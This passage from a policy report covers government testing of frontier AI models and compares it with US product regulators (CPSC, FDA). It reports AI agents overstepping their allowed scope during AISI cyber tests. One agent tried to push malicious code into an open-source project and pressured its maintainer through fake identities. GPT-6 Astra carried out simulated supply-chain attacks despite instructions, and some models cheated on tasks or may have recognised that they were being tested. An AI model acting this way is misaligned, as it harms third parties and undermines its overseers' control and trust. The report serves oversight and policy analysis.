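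Mythos Preview made ten attempts at this range, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It finished the range in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part.

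AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, because the ranges had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The research group Epoch AI and the news site The Decoder identify it as the version Anthropic's partners received. The results AISI published in April therefore understated the capabilities of the model partners were using. A law that made release depend on a test would have to specify which version the developer must submit and what happens if the developer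 keeps training it afterwards.

Most of what AISI tells developers is private. TIME found that AISI often did not publish its results or disclose whether the company had acted on them. AISI cited security and intellectual-property reasons. Some findings appear in the developer's system card.

AISI needs the developer's consent to get early access, to have safeguards switched off and to look inside a closed model. It can choose its tasks and test open-weight models without consent, and it can test a public service much as any customer could. AISI can publish what it likes about such models, but it also has to consider its access to future ones. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

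### The July incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had the developers' classifiers switched off, as was usual in its cyber tests. It also gave the AI agents (models working on their own over many steps) live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

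AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that affected or targeted real people and organisations. They took place between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

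Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often the two models misbehave, because most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour.

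The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Because the agents had that access and no classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI also had some warning, since on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

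The set-up doesn't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since some did so even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before its public release. This time nothing could reach a real target, because other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the internet (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI again had the cyber classifiers switched off and asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation.

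Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain its behaviour.

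Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real user who approves requests without reading them might have a similar effect.

The main weakness of this test is that Astra may have noticed that the scenario was simulated and behaved differently. It could have been more reckless because it believed nothing was real, or more careful because it believed someone was watching. Models can infer a lot about their surroundings. In an experiment AISI described in April, an open-source agent confined to a test environment identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. AISI's move from the live internet to a simulation therefore made the test much safer but probably less realistic.

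AISI's figures for Astra also differ from OpenAI's. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI found that Astra was worse than Sol. The tests were different, so both sets of figures may be correct. But the launch announcement omitted independent findings that Astra had attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI included them only in the longer system card. Customers who read only the announcement would have had good reason to think that Astra was much better behaved than Sol.

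### The hardened range

By the summer, the best models were close to the limit of what AISI's older tests could measure. The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier ranges, had working defences and no deliberately planted way in.

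Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two of the first models to try the simulation solved it consistently, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. After what had happened in July, AISI kept internet access disabled.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

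AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve their performance. It is less convincing about real companies, because a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Some standard Windows protections were also off because they did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

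Most of AISI's best-known results concern cyberattacks, partly because a test can show clearly whether an attack succeeded. The institute also tests for biological risks. In October it reported on open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found this safeguard effective, but further training could sometimes undo it, a particular problem for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

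### What CAISI has published

CAISI, the American institute, has published much less about unreleased models. Its clearest public results from such tests date from 2024, when it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to TIME, the two institutes found the Claude model better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that testers could routinely get round its safeguards.

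Since its renaming, CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without the developers' permission. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

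These comparisons are useful to anyone choosing a model, but CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry. Its findings would be easier to trust as neutral if it published equally detailed results for American models. It is less free to publish those because it gets access to American models before release only through voluntary agreements.

### Did testing change anything?

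The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that its access to models and to developers' methods lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. That total does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

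The best evidence that the institutes' findings lead to fixes comes from the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let someone take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI had separately sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. At about the same time, Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards because of one jailbreak the institutes had found.

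These accounts may be somewhat flattering, since companies like to appear cooperative. They are still more credible than a general statement about partnership, because they name the product and the kind of fault and are slightly embarrassing to the company. They show that testing can lead to better safeguards, but not that an institute's findings have kept a model off the market.

The more dramatic restrictions of 2026 had causes other than institute testing. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 and to Anthropic's new classifier. The developer that delayed its general launch in June did so at the US government's request. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk and added safeguards after its own investigation. In one test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws.

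It is harder to tell whether AISI's results led to changes in GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks after the model's release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's explanation that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company had then shipped the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber help. OpenAI also required extra security vetting for wider access. AISI's results may have prompted some of these measures, or OpenAI may have already planned them. To find out, an outsider would need to see dated correspondence, or a system card that listed each finding and the change that followed it.

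AISI's influence on people other than developers is easier to see. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to install security updates within hours rather than days. According to TRT Haber, Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw the findings before saying it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. AISI didn't need power over OpenAI for any of this, but it did need to be able to test the model with its safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

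### Late, partial and refused access

Developers have limited AISI's access from the start, and most of the major ones were still doing so in May 2024. By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, but TIME could confirm pre-release tests for only three of the leading ones. AISI received the launch version of Fable 5 but thought it had too little time to test it.

The most serious interruption came in September 2026, after the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official defended the request because "they're American companies", and said that it had been the policy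 for every new frontier model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration reversed its request in October. By then all three models had been on sale for more than two weeks. Even a 17-day delay would have used up the whole period in which a pre-release test of those models could have helped.

The July incident may lead developers to attach more conditions to testers' access. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. The next day OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review will cover how OpenAI agrees the scope of a test and when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards. It will also set expectations for monitoring and for when testers must stop.

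Those are sensible things to review after an evaluation that affected real people, but they would also give the developer more say over a test of its own product. A developer could refuse a risky but informative test on safety grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the safety concern was genuine. The institutes and developers could address this by agreeing on common rules in advance, and OpenAI has said it wants to bring them together to work on shared practices.

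### Monitoring after release

An institute can keep testing a model after launch. AISI tests some models again when it gets a newer version or builds a harder task, as it did with Mythos Preview in May and with GPT-6 Astra in December. Repeat tests matter because a model's measured ability can rise without any change to the model. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power. A model that passed a safety test on a small computing budget could therefore fail the same test a year later, when computing is cheaper.

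AISI also tracks trends across models. It estimates the longest cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

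These estimates are rough. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer tell where those models would begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, so the results understate what a model could do with more. But the research group METR has found a similar doubling time of about four months for software tasks, which makes it less likely that the trend is due to AISI's choice of tasks.

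The most important trend for blocking a release is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag has since shortened, and Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. AISI published a report about a week after discovering the July incident, and planned an independent review by METR. It also promised live monitoring of its runs and tighter limits on internet access, and began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. In October it described the security changes it had made since the incident and published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

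AISI can learn about its own accidents this way, but it cannot see most of what happens when the public uses a model, because the developer has the records of customers' requests. In September, for example, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. An institute would normally learn of such cases only if the company told it. EU law already requires the providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

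## How the Consumer Product Safety Commission removes dangerous products

Products generally go on sale without the CPSC's approval, but the agency can order a company to stop selling a dangerous product and to refund its buyers. It seldom does so, because most companies agree to a recall first, and a company that refuses can fight the agency for years.

### What the CPSC regulates

Congress created the commission through the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which it has amended several times. The Act applies to any "article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, explains that this includes products consumers don't buy themselves, such as promotional gifts and items a school buys for its pupils. The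 Act also covers a product sold mainly to businesses if its consumer sales are more than occasional.

The commission is responsible for well over 10,000 kinds of product, including cribs, lawn mowers and garage door openers. The Consumer Product Safety Act excludes tobacco, motor vehicles, pesticides, firearms, aircraft, boats, food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. Most of these have their own regulator, but no federal agency can order the recall of a defective gun.

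The Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so a product that causes only financial loss is outside the commission's remit.

### Standards, bans and testing

The CPSC can set a mandatory standard for how a product must perform or what warnings it must carry. It must first find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. If the industry has a voluntary standard that would reduce the risk enough and that most companies are likely to follow, the commission must rely on that instead. To ban a product, it must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public.

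Congress added much of this procedure in 1981. The Congressional Research Service counted about 40 mandatory rules and bans issued between 1972 and 2018, most of them before the change. For some products, including toys, cribs and all-terrain vehicles, Congress later told the commission to write rules and let it use a simpler procedure.

A company can challenge a rule in a federal appeals court, which must strike it down unless substantial evidence supports the commission's findings. In 2014 the CPSC in effect banned sets of small, powerful magnets, which can clamp together through the walls of the intestine and injure children who swallow them. Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company, challenged the rule, and in 2016 the court threw it out because the commission had not adequately supported its findings on costs and benefits. The CPSC did not issue a new magnet standard until 2022.

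Consumer products generally do not have to be checked before sale, but products for children aged 12 or under are the main exception. If a safety rule applies to such a product, the manufacturer must send samples to an accredited outside laboratory and use the test results to certify that the product complies. *AI-Relevant Regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that there are more than 400 such laboratories worldwide.

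The manufacturer must test again after any material change to the product, and at regular intervals while production continues. The Act makes it illegal to exert undue influence on how a laboratory tests products or reports the results.

The commission does not approve these products, and a laboratory checks only that they comply with existing rules. Companies can test and certify other products covered by a rule themselves. A new kind of product that no rule covers can go on sale without testing or certification.

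### From a report to a recall

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC about dangerous products. They must report "immediately", which the commission interprets as within 24 hours, once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission also collects injury data from a sample of hospital emergency rooms, buys death certificates for deaths that may involve a product, and runs a public database of complaints.

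The commission can order a recall when a product presents a "substantial product hazard". The term covers a breach of a safety rule or a defect in the product, if either creates a substantial risk of injury. Whether a defect does so depends on its pattern, the number of products sold, the severity of the risk and other factors, so a rare defect can qualify if it kills people, as can a milder one in a product that millions of people own. The commission must compare costs and benefits before making a rule, but not before ordering a recall.

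Most recalls happen without a CPSC order. Patrick Furbush described the usual process in an August 2021 article for the National Association of Attorneys General. CPSC staff make a preliminary determination that the product is hazardous, then negotiate a plan with the company to warn the public and fix, replace or refund the product. Under the Fast Track programme, a company that is ready to start a recall within 20 business days can skip the preliminary determination, which saves time and avoids an official finding against its product.

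These recalls are voluntary, but once the CPSC has announced one, it is illegal for anyone to sell the recalled product.

If a company refuses to recall a product, the commission can begin a formal case and hold a hearing. If the commission finds a substantial hazard, it can order the company to stop distribution, notify customers, and repair, replace or refund the product. Before 2008 the company could choose among those three remedies, but the commission now decides. While the case is pending, the commission can ask a federal court to halt sales for up to 30 days at a time. The company can challenge the final order in court. Furbush reports that the commission brought only six of these cases between 2010 and 2020, and that most lasted more than a year, with one taking almost seven.

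When a product poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury, the commission can act faster by suing in a federal district court, which can order a recall or have the product seized. Once it has sued, the commission can order the company to stop distribution without a hearing, but it must withdraw the order if the judge finds no imminent hazard. The Congressional Research Service describes this power as rarely used. Even in an emergency, the CPSC must put its case to a judge, which the Commerce Department did not have to do before it restricted Claude Fable 5.

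### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton, an American exercise equipment company, began selling the Tread+ treadmill in 2018 for about $4,300. Its raised belt could pull a child, a pet or an object under the back of the machine.

Peloton received its first reports of this in December 2018. The American Prospect (2025) says the company received over 100 in 2018 and 2019, including reports of broken bones. Peloton did not report the problem to the CPSC until 4 March 2021, by which time it knew of more than 150 incidents and the death of a child. Two weeks later its chief executive disclosed the death publicly, but the company kept selling the machine.

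On 17 April the CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using the Tread+. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but on 5 May it agreed with the CPSC to recall about 125,000 machines. Its chief executive admitted that the company's first response had been a mistake. Owners could get a full refund or have Peloton move the treadmill to a room that children and pets could not enter. Peloton also added a passcode lock to the software, and in 2023 it began offering a guard for the back of the machine.

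In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing 38 of the treadmills after the recall. The company's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.6 billion.

Nearly 29 months passed between the first reports and the recall, but only two came after Peloton reported to the CPSC. A regulator that acts after sale depends heavily on companies to report promptly, and Peloton had little commercial reason to do so. A former CPSC employee told The American Prospect that the case showed how enforcement gets reluctant companies to negotiate. The threat of a compulsory recall probably helped, but Peloton agreed to a recall 18 days after a public warning, before the commission had ordered one. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the agency's legal powers.

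### Limits on naming a company

Section 6(b) of the Act makes it harder for the CPSC to issue that kind of warning. Before it publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, the commission must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and publishing it is fair. The company can ask a court to block publication.

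The commission can shorten the notice period if public health and safety require it. The restrictions do not apply if it has reason to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, or if it has sued over an imminent hazard. They therefore cause the most trouble with new products that no rule covers.

Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, was one of these when it went on sale in 2009. As babies died, the CPSC warned parents about inclined sleepers in general, but at first it could not name the Rock 'n Play. Then some of the agency's data accidentally reached the magazine Consumer Reports, which published an article on the deaths. The CPSC told Fisher-Price it intended to name the product, and the company raised no legal objection. Fisher-Price announced a recall in April 2019, on the day the commission issued its warning.

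Elliot Kaye, a former chairman of the CPSC, told Congress that year, "People die because of Section 6(b)." Nancy Nord, a former acting chairman, disputed that the section lets companies control what the agency publishes. Supporters also argue that it protects companies from being condemned in the press over inaccurate information. The commission can overrule a company's objections, as Nord said, but negotiating with the company takes time, and the Rock 'n Play recall came only after a leak. In 2021, the House oversight committee recommended repealing section 6(b). It also proposed requiring companies to satisfy the CPSC that a new infant product was safe before selling it, if no mandatory standard covered the product.

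### Amazon's challenge

On 14 July 2021 the CPSC filed a complaint against Amazon over products that Amazon stored and shipped for other companies selling on its website. The products included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hair dryers without protection against electric shock, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

Amazon had already notified some of the buyers and given them credit. The commission argued that this was not enough because Amazon had not properly warned the public or made sure people destroyed the products. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, Amazon replied that it had already done almost everything the commission wanted.

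The main legal dispute was whether Amazon was a distributor or a "third-party logistics provider", a business that only receives, holds or transports products and does not own them. The Act exempts such providers, and Amazon said it was one. In July 2024 the commission decided that Amazon was a distributor and therefore responsible for a recall of more than 400,000 items. Its final order, in January 2025, required Amazon to notify buyers again and refund those who showed that they had disposed of the product. Amazon sued two months later to overturn the order.

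The commission took three and a half years to reach a final order, even though the danger of the products was hardly in dispute. Most of the argument was about which company was legally responsible.

### Imports and penalties

The CPSC can stop some products at the border. Customs officials must refuse entry to imports that break a safety rule, lack a required certificate or have a defect that amounts to a substantial hazard. The owner can ask for a hearing or, in some cases, permission to fix the goods. If the goods are still refused, the government destroys them unless it lets the owner export them. This is the closest the agency comes to blocking ordinary products before they are sold, but it can inspect only a small share of what arrives.

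A company that knowingly breaks the Act, including by failing to report a hazard, faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations. The commission adjusts these limits for inflation every five years, and since 2022 they have been $120,000 and $17.15 million. A company is treated as knowing what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care. A knowing and wilful violation can also bring up to five years in prison.

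The maximum fine could ruin a small importer. A large company might decide that the profits from another year of sales would exceed the fine, although it would also have to consider lawsuits from injured customers and possible prison sentences for its managers.

### Budget, staff and results

The CPSC is small for an agency with such a broad remit. In 2017 it had about 560 employees and a budget of $126 million. By April 2025 it had just over 500 employees, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), and Congress gave it about $151 million for the 2025 financial year. It has since lost more staff.

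PolicyRisk (2026), an unsigned reference site, estimates that there are 300 to 400 recalls a year, covering about 30 million items. The number may now be higher. Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026) reports that Brien Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that average monthly recalls had risen by 73 per cent and unilateral warnings by 159 per cent. He was seeking confirmation as a commissioner, so he had good reason to present the agency's record favourably. The rise in warnings is also not a clear sign of success, because although the CPSC can issue a warning without a company's agreement, a warning does not give the buyer a refund.

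Announcing a recall also does not get the product out of people's homes. At a workshop in 2017, CPSC staff reported that companies had corrected about 65 per cent of recalled items overall, but only about 6 per cent of those already in consumers' hands. Companies can easily pull unsold stock from warehouses and shops, but many buyers never hear about a recall or do not bother to respond. The 6 per cent figure may be too low, since some people throw a dangerous product away without telling the manufacturer, but others keep using it. When the CPSC and Fisher-Price repeated the Rock 'n Play recall in January 2023, they reported about 100 deaths, at least eight of them after the first recall.

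### The removal of the commissioners

Congress designed the CPSC to have some independence from the president. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. Under the Act, the president can remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., without claiming neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal that the commission's statute allows. A federal judge in Maryland ordered their reinstatement in June, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July, removing them from office again.

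In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the members of some independent agencies from dismissal (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* (2026) predicts that the decision will also defeat challenges to the CPSC removals. Only an agency that exercises no executive power may still fall outside the president's removal power, and the CPSC would be hard to describe that way because it enforces recalls.

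The removals left two Republicans, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. The Act normally requires three commissioners for a quorum, the minimum number needed to make decisions, but allows two to act for six months. Before Dziak resigned in August 2025, he and Feldman delegated nearly all of the commission's authority to the chairman, according to Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026). Feldman, the acting chairman, then ran the agency as its only commissioner for about a year. The arrangement allowed recalls to continue, but it gave one person powers that Congress had meant for a bipartisan group. Companies might also argue that the agency's orders from that period were invalid.

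The administration's 2026 budget request also proposed abolishing the CPSC as a separate agency and moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, under an assistant secretary with a budget of $135 million. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* called the plan unrealistic and dangerous because the department was also losing staff and money. The move needed an act of Congress, and in late 2026 the CPSC was still a separate agency.

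The CPSC regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, when Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, who had taken office in August, according to the agency's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). All three are Republicans, and the other two seats are empty. On 10 November, Trump nominated Feldman to be permanent chairman and to serve another seven-year term. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) advises companies to expect an active commission.

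The CPSC said in an October 2026 press release that its inspector general had recognised progress on longstanding management problems. The following month, Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reported that former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can be better managed and still have too few investigators.

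### Does the Act cover software?

Software inside a physical product probably falls under the Act as a "component part". If faulty code made a heater overheat, the CPSC could treat the heater as defective and accept a software update as the repair. Peloton's passcode lock was part of the response to a mechanical danger.

It is much less clear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own, such as a chatbot that people use through a website. That depends mainly on whether such software is an "article", a term the Act does not define.

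Courts have said that "consumer product" should be read liberally, because Congress passed the Act to protect people from injury. A federal appeals court has read "article" to mean "a distinct article of commerce", which could describe a chatbot subscription. Being free would not exclude a chatbot, since the Act also covers products that consumers use without buying. *AI-Relevant Regulation* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic list their models as products on their websites, though a marketing label is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1972. Product-liability law offers somewhat better support for treating chatbots as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed defective-design claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, treating the app as a product for that purpose. But that case concerned state law on compensation, and it does not decide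 what the CPSC may regulate.

The narrower reading is that an article is a physical thing. In 2015 another federal appeals court read the same word in a trade statute this way and held that it did not include digital data sent electronically. The remedies in the Consumer Product Safety Act also fit physical goods best. They include seizing products, refusing them at the border, destroying them and preventing companies from stockpiling them before a ban.

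Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading for a chatbot or a hosted AI model, although none appears to have decided the question under this Act. To test the broader reading, the commission could choose a case in which a chatbot had contributed to a user's physical injury. Its case would be much weaker against a model whose main danger was that it could help someone break into a bank's computers, because the Act does not cover purely financial harm. Congress could remove much of the doubt by adding software to the definition of a consumer product, but the commission would still have to show a risk of physical injury or illness.

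## How drugs, aircraft and cars are kept off the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a product off the American market by withholding approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars, acts mostly after sale, much as the CPSC does. Advance approval has sometimes let dangerous products through, and it can delay useful ones by years.

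### Drugs

The U.S. Code's drug statute, *New drugs*, prohibits anyone from selling a new drug until the FDA has approved it. The company must submit full reports of its tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe", so it must also refuse when the results are inconclusive.

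The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, normally from well-controlled clinical trials. The FDA can accept a single trial if other evidence confirms it. Every drug has side effects, so the agency weighs risks against benefits and tolerates far more harm from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

After laboratory and animal tests, companies usually run human trials of a drug in three phases. In Phase 1, they look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they test the drug on up to several hundred patients, and in Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The trials often take six years or more, and about one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 wins approval.

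Whether a company can proceed without a response from the FDA depends on the stage. It may start testing a drug on people 30 days after submitting its plans, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", for example because the trial would put participants at unreasonable risk. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, but it must give its reasons in writing and answer a request to lift it within 30 days.

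A company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The statute gives the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company still cannot sell if the agency misses that deadline. Under the matching regulation, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules), the agency replies with either an approval or a "complete response letter", which explains why it cannot approve the drug as things stand.

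Congress chose that default after a harmful drug nearly reached the American market. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, a rule similar to the one in the American AI Security Act. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The company had meanwhile given tablets to over 1,000 American doctors under the loose rules for trials, and some American children were among the injured. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, required proof that drugs work and tightened the rules on trials.

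The FDA aims to decide on most wholly new drugs within ten months, or six for priority cases, after a 60-day check that the application is complete. Company fees have paid for extra reviewers since 1992, and a typical review has fallen from about two years to about one. Trials therefore account for most of the wait for a new drug.

A company needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to an approved drug, such as a new formula, or markets the drug for a new use. It only has to notify the agency of minor manufacturing changes. This would be awkward for software that its makers retrain every few months, so the FDA has developed an alternative for medical devices that use AI. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA invites manufacturers to submit a plan of future changes with the original application. The plan describes each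 change, how the company will develop and test it, and what effect it could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The maker of a program that reads X-rays could, for instance, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and commit to a minimum accuracy for the retrained version. The arrangement works only for changes that the company can foresee and test.

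The FDA has less power over a drug once it is on sale. It normally needs new evidence to withdraw an approval, and must give notice and offer a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but cannot delegate that decision. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. A company can appeal against a withdrawal, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court decides otherwise. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, finds that the agency's powers and its success in using them drop sharply after a drug reaches the market. Companies still have a reason to cooperate, because they will need the FDA's approval for their next drug.

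The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known recent case of a harmful drug that passed the FDA's review. The agency approved it in 1999, and the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Less severe problems often emerge after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that of 222 new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, about a third later needed a serious new warning or safety alert, or came off the market. Only three were withdrawn. Trials on a few thousand people can easily miss a side effect that is rare or takes years to appear.

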